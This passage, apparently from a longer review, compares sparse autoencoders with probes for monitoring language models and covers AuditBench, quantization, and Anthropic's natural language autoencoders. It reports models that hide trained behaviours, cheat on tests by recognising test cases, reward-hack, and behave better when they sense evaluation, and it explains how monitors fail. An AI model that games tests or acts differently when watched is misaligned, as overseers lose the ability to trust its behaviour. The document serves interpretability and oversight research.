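
A linear probe on the raw activation would separate the two groups perfectly using only the second number. The features are the same for both groups, so no classifier that uses them could do better than guessing. The SAE's training does little to prevent this, because leaving out a difference that is small compared with the rest of the activation adds little to the reconstruction error.

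An SAE can offer the same information in a more convenient form. If a concept has its own feature, a probe needs one weight instead of thousands, and should be able to learn it from few examples. The cut-off in the encoder also lets a linear probe on features draw distinctions that a linear probe on activations can't. Suppose an activation is a single number that is 0 on the texts of interest and either −2 or 2 on all others. No single threshold separates 0 from both −2 and 2. But if an SAE had one feature for positive values and one for negative values, both would be inactive at 0 and one would be active otherwise, so the sum of their strengths would separate the groups. However, a nonlinear classifier, such as the small neural network in the comparison, can also do this with raw activations.

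The expected advantage with few examples did not appear either. A likely reason is that someone has to find the right feature first. With ten labelled texts and a dictionary of 16,000 or a million features, many irrelevant features will separate the two groups by chance, as they did in the coherence example.

None of this shows that SAE features are the wrong units of computation. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true variables might give a probe only a mild advantage.

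### Harmful intent, known concepts and personal data

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on a task closer to real monitoring, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts (*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, March 2025). The test included kinds of prompt that were absent from the training data. Linear probes did very well on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 features fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.

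Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had predicted the opposite. It had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to be more robust on unfamiliar data, because it would have fewer accidental patterns to rely on. The "living room" feature shows that this reasoning fails when a readable feature is itself an accidental pattern, such as the English wording of a concept.

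AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues released in January 2025, compares methods for detecting concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for steering the models towards them. SAE features were not competitive at either task. One of the best detection methods was also one of the simplest. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, then measures how far a new activation points in that direction. For steering, asking the model in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. The concepts came from the labels of SAE features, and the basic SAE method used the feature that carried the label. Wrong labels are common and may explain some of the SAEs' poor results, but a developer who picked features by their labels would have the same problem.

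Although other comparisons have gone against SAEs, Tillman and Mossing found in April 2025 that SAE probes that pool features over tokens worked better for activation monitoring than ordinary probes on raw activations. They recommend a third method, prompted probing, where the extra computing time is acceptable, because it needed less training data and generalised well. This method adds a description of the monitoring task to the text, lets the model process it, and trains a probe on the resulting activations. As with the earlier Anthropic report, the SAE probes' advantage may depend on how well the ordinary probes combined information from different tokens.

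In 2025, Goodfire and the Japanese technology company Rakuten built detectors for personal data, such as names and addresses, in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. They trained the detectors on synthetic messages and needed them to work on real ones. SAE probes carried over to the real messages better than probes on raw activations. The DeepMind team had hoped for this kind of robustness but did not find it. This is only one task, however, and in a comparison across more than a hundred tasks there were always a few on which SAE probes did best. A developer who already has a suitable SAE could reasonably try both kinds of probe and keep whichever does better on realistic data.

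### Finding what nobody thought to label

An SAE needs no labels, so its features can point to variables that nobody was looking for. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that almost all of the negative results concern known concepts and do not weaken the case for using SAEs to discover unknown ones.

Nanda and colleagues largely agree. They consider SAEs a powerful tool for discovery, citing the features for known and unknown entities, the extraction of a hidden goal from a model, and evidence that models plan ahead. When researchers already know what they want to study, Nanda and colleagues recommend building a labelled dataset instead. The entity features fit this advice, because researchers found them with SAEs, but a linear probe had the higher AUROC in the replication on Qwen3.6-27B.

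Kantamneni and colleagues tested a modest form of discovery, finding flaws in datasets. In one task, which was to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text, a feature that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. The researchers found that this was because the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A probe trained on this dataset would partly detect final full stops.

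The other flaw was in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text was also active on many sentences labelled grammatical, and most of those turned out to contain mistakes. The researchers had three language models label 1,000 sentences, and the majority label differed from the original on 25%. That probably overstates the number of wrong labels, since native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with only 13%.

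They then scored several classifiers against the majority's judgements. The single feature and an ordinary probe were about equally accurate overall. The feature was much more accurate on the sentences with wrong labels, so it must have been less accurate on the rest. This makes sense because the probe had learned from the faulty labels, while the SAE had never seen them.

In both cases, an ordinary probe could have revealed the flaw. The researchers ran one over 2.8 million tokens of general text, looked at where its score was highest, and found punctuation again. But they did this only after learning from the SAE what to expect, so it is unclear whether they would have noticed the flaw with the probe alone. SAE features can also be inspected one by one, unlike a probe's single direction, which mixes everything useful for the task.

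### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

AuditBench tests discovery more directly, because the investigator does not know what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways. The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model and sometimes has one extra tool. At the end, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any is right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

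The most successful tools got the model to write in unusual situations and did not use its activations. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, it continues an answer that someone else has begun. In the "scaffolded" versions, another language model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once and returns all the results to the investigator.

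| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. As a group, tools that use activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had been trained not to confess it using the milder of two methods. On models trained with the stronger method, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

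SAE features helped most with a model that was biased against AI regulation. The investigator found this bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. Some of the features were about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts with activation oracles, which are language models that describe another model's activations, and in 15 of 16 with either scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

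In another case, the investigator missed a clue in the SAE features. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is much easier to check whether evidence fits a known behaviour than to guess the behaviour from the evidence. A more capable investigator might therefore learn more from the same features.

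The comparison also put SAEs at somewhat of a disadvantage. The scaffolded tools accept a hint from the investigator and generate new inputs to match, but the SAE tool always returns features from the same 50 general prompts. Such prompts would rarely trigger one of the hidden behaviours, which was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the tools that use activations revealed it. An SAE tool that let the investigator choose the text might do better. The results are good evidence against giving an agent a fixed list of features, but weaker evidence against using SAEs to help a person or agent who can follow up on what they find.

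### What can break a feature monitor

A monitor that works when a developer builds it may stop working later, most obviously when the developer retrains the SAE. Many features don't reappear after retraining, so the one the monitor relies on may have no counterpart in the new SAE, and the developer has to select and test features again.

Updating the language model can also make an SAE work less well, because the SAE was trained on the old model's activations. This doesn't always happen, since SAEs trained on Gemma's base version still worked for steering its chat version. But an old SAE is unlikely to have a separate feature for something the model learned only in the update, which might be exactly what a monitor should catch. AuditBench may have had this problem, since its SAE was trained on the original Llama model and not on the versions with hidden behaviours.

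A less obvious cause is quantization, which means storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, a 4-bit version has steps of 0.1, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. An 8-bit version has steps of about 0.0055, so the same weight becomes 0.342. Developers usually check the result by measuring perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the prediction loss in bits, so a loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8.

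Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether features survive this. Duan ran the original and the quantized model on the same text, encoded both sets of activations with the same SAE, and calculated the correlation between each feature's strengths before and after. A feature survived if the correlation was above 0.9. The table shows the change in perplexity and the share of features that survived:

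| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: perplexity | Pythia-70M: survived | Gemma 2 2B: perplexity | Gemma 2 2B: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 6 bits, Gemma's perplexity had risen by only 4%, yet almost half of its features had fallen below the threshold. When perplexity was measured differently, the 6-bit version even seemed better than the original. Such improvements are probably measurement noise, since rounding to 7 bits is unlikely to help a model that rounding to 8 bits harmed. But they support Duan's main point that perplexity is a poor guide to the state of the features.

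The damage at moderate precision was mostly mild. None of Gemma's features fell below a correlation of 0.5 at 6 bits, and nearly all survived at 8 bits. Features with weak peak activations were damaged most. At 6 bits, 5% of the quarter of Gemma's features with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. A developer could therefore predict fairly well which features will survive and choose among those. Duan is a single author who tested two small models with the simplest kind of rounding, and more careful quantization should do less damage.

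The survival figures may be too optimistic for monitoring because correlation ignores changes of scale. If quantization turned a feature's strengths of 2, 4 and 8 into 1, 2 and 4, the correlation would be a perfect 1. But a monitor that raised an alarm above 5 would miss the third case, which it would have caught before quantization. Duan also left out features active on fewer than 0.1% of tokens, which could include those for rare misbehaviour.

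The same changes in the model also affect probes on raw activations, and Duan did not test whether probes hold up better. Probes are easier to replace, though, because a developer who has the labelled examples can retrain one on the new model with little effort, while training a new suite of SAEs is a large project.

### What AI companies use

Google DeepMind's team had begun to scale back its work on SAEs by March 2025, and in December it explained its broader change of direction. Nanda and colleagues write that the team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, but learned little from this about whether SAEs were useful. The team now measures progress on concrete tasks and starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the chain of thought, and tries more complex ones only when those fail. It concluded that SAEs did not justify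 the amount of effort the field was putting into them, but not that they were useless. It also released Gemma Scope 2 in December.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that its rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model could often tell that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, using a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better, although SAEs were partly meant to supply cleaner directions for this kind of work.

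Goodfire has similarly turned to probes to monitor for reward hacking, though it trained the SAEs that AuditBench used. Reward hacking is when a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by copying a known solution or exploiting a flaw in the grading. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts across three leading open models and three benchmarks for agents.

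The probes use a difference between averages, as in AxBench's simple detector, computed from short synthetic pieces of code. To find out what the direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests instead of in ordinary use. This method is the standard way to label an SAE feature, and it works on any direction, so probes can be interpreted too. Goodfire reports that the probes caught cases that a language model reading the chain of thought had missed, and that they worked well outside their training data. The company sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be valuable.

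OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as part of the company's internal monitoring.

Anthropic has put more effort into turning activations directly into text. Its introduction to the method, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives the reason that tools such as SAEs have been informative but "don't speak for themselves", since someone still has to interpret their output. A natural language autoencoder has the same overall plan as an SAE, with a written description in place of the list of active features:

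1. A language model called the verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. A second language model, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and trains the reconstructor to make better use of them.

Both begin as copies of the model under study. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) first train them on summaries of the preceding text, because otherwise the verbalizer writes nonsense. At that stage, the reconstructions account for about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to 60–80%. Unlike an SAE, the verbalizer is not limited to a fixed dictionary, and it can state how ideas relate to each other.

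The descriptions helped explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. According to the descriptions, the model had taken small cues in the prompt as signs that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Other descriptions indicated that the model suspected it was being tested, although it didn't write this. Such descriptions were more common for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the signal were genuine.

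Editing a description can also change what the model does. While Opus 4.6 was planning a rhyme on "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to be about a mouse. They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the two outputs. With strong enough steering, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd.

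The verbalizer's main weakness is that its descriptions can contain false details. A description of a text about a royal dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually fit the theme even when the details are false, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Good reconstruction does not guarantee a faithful description, just as it does not guarantee the right features in an SAE. A badly labelled SAE feature misleads in the same way each time, so people can find and correct the mistake, whereas a verbalizer can produce a new error for every activation. The verbalizer is also much slower, because a large language model has to write a passage for each activation, while an SAE encoder needs a single matrix multiplication.

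Anthropic nevertheless sees a growing need for monitors that use activations. Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes the chain of thought less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey adds that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
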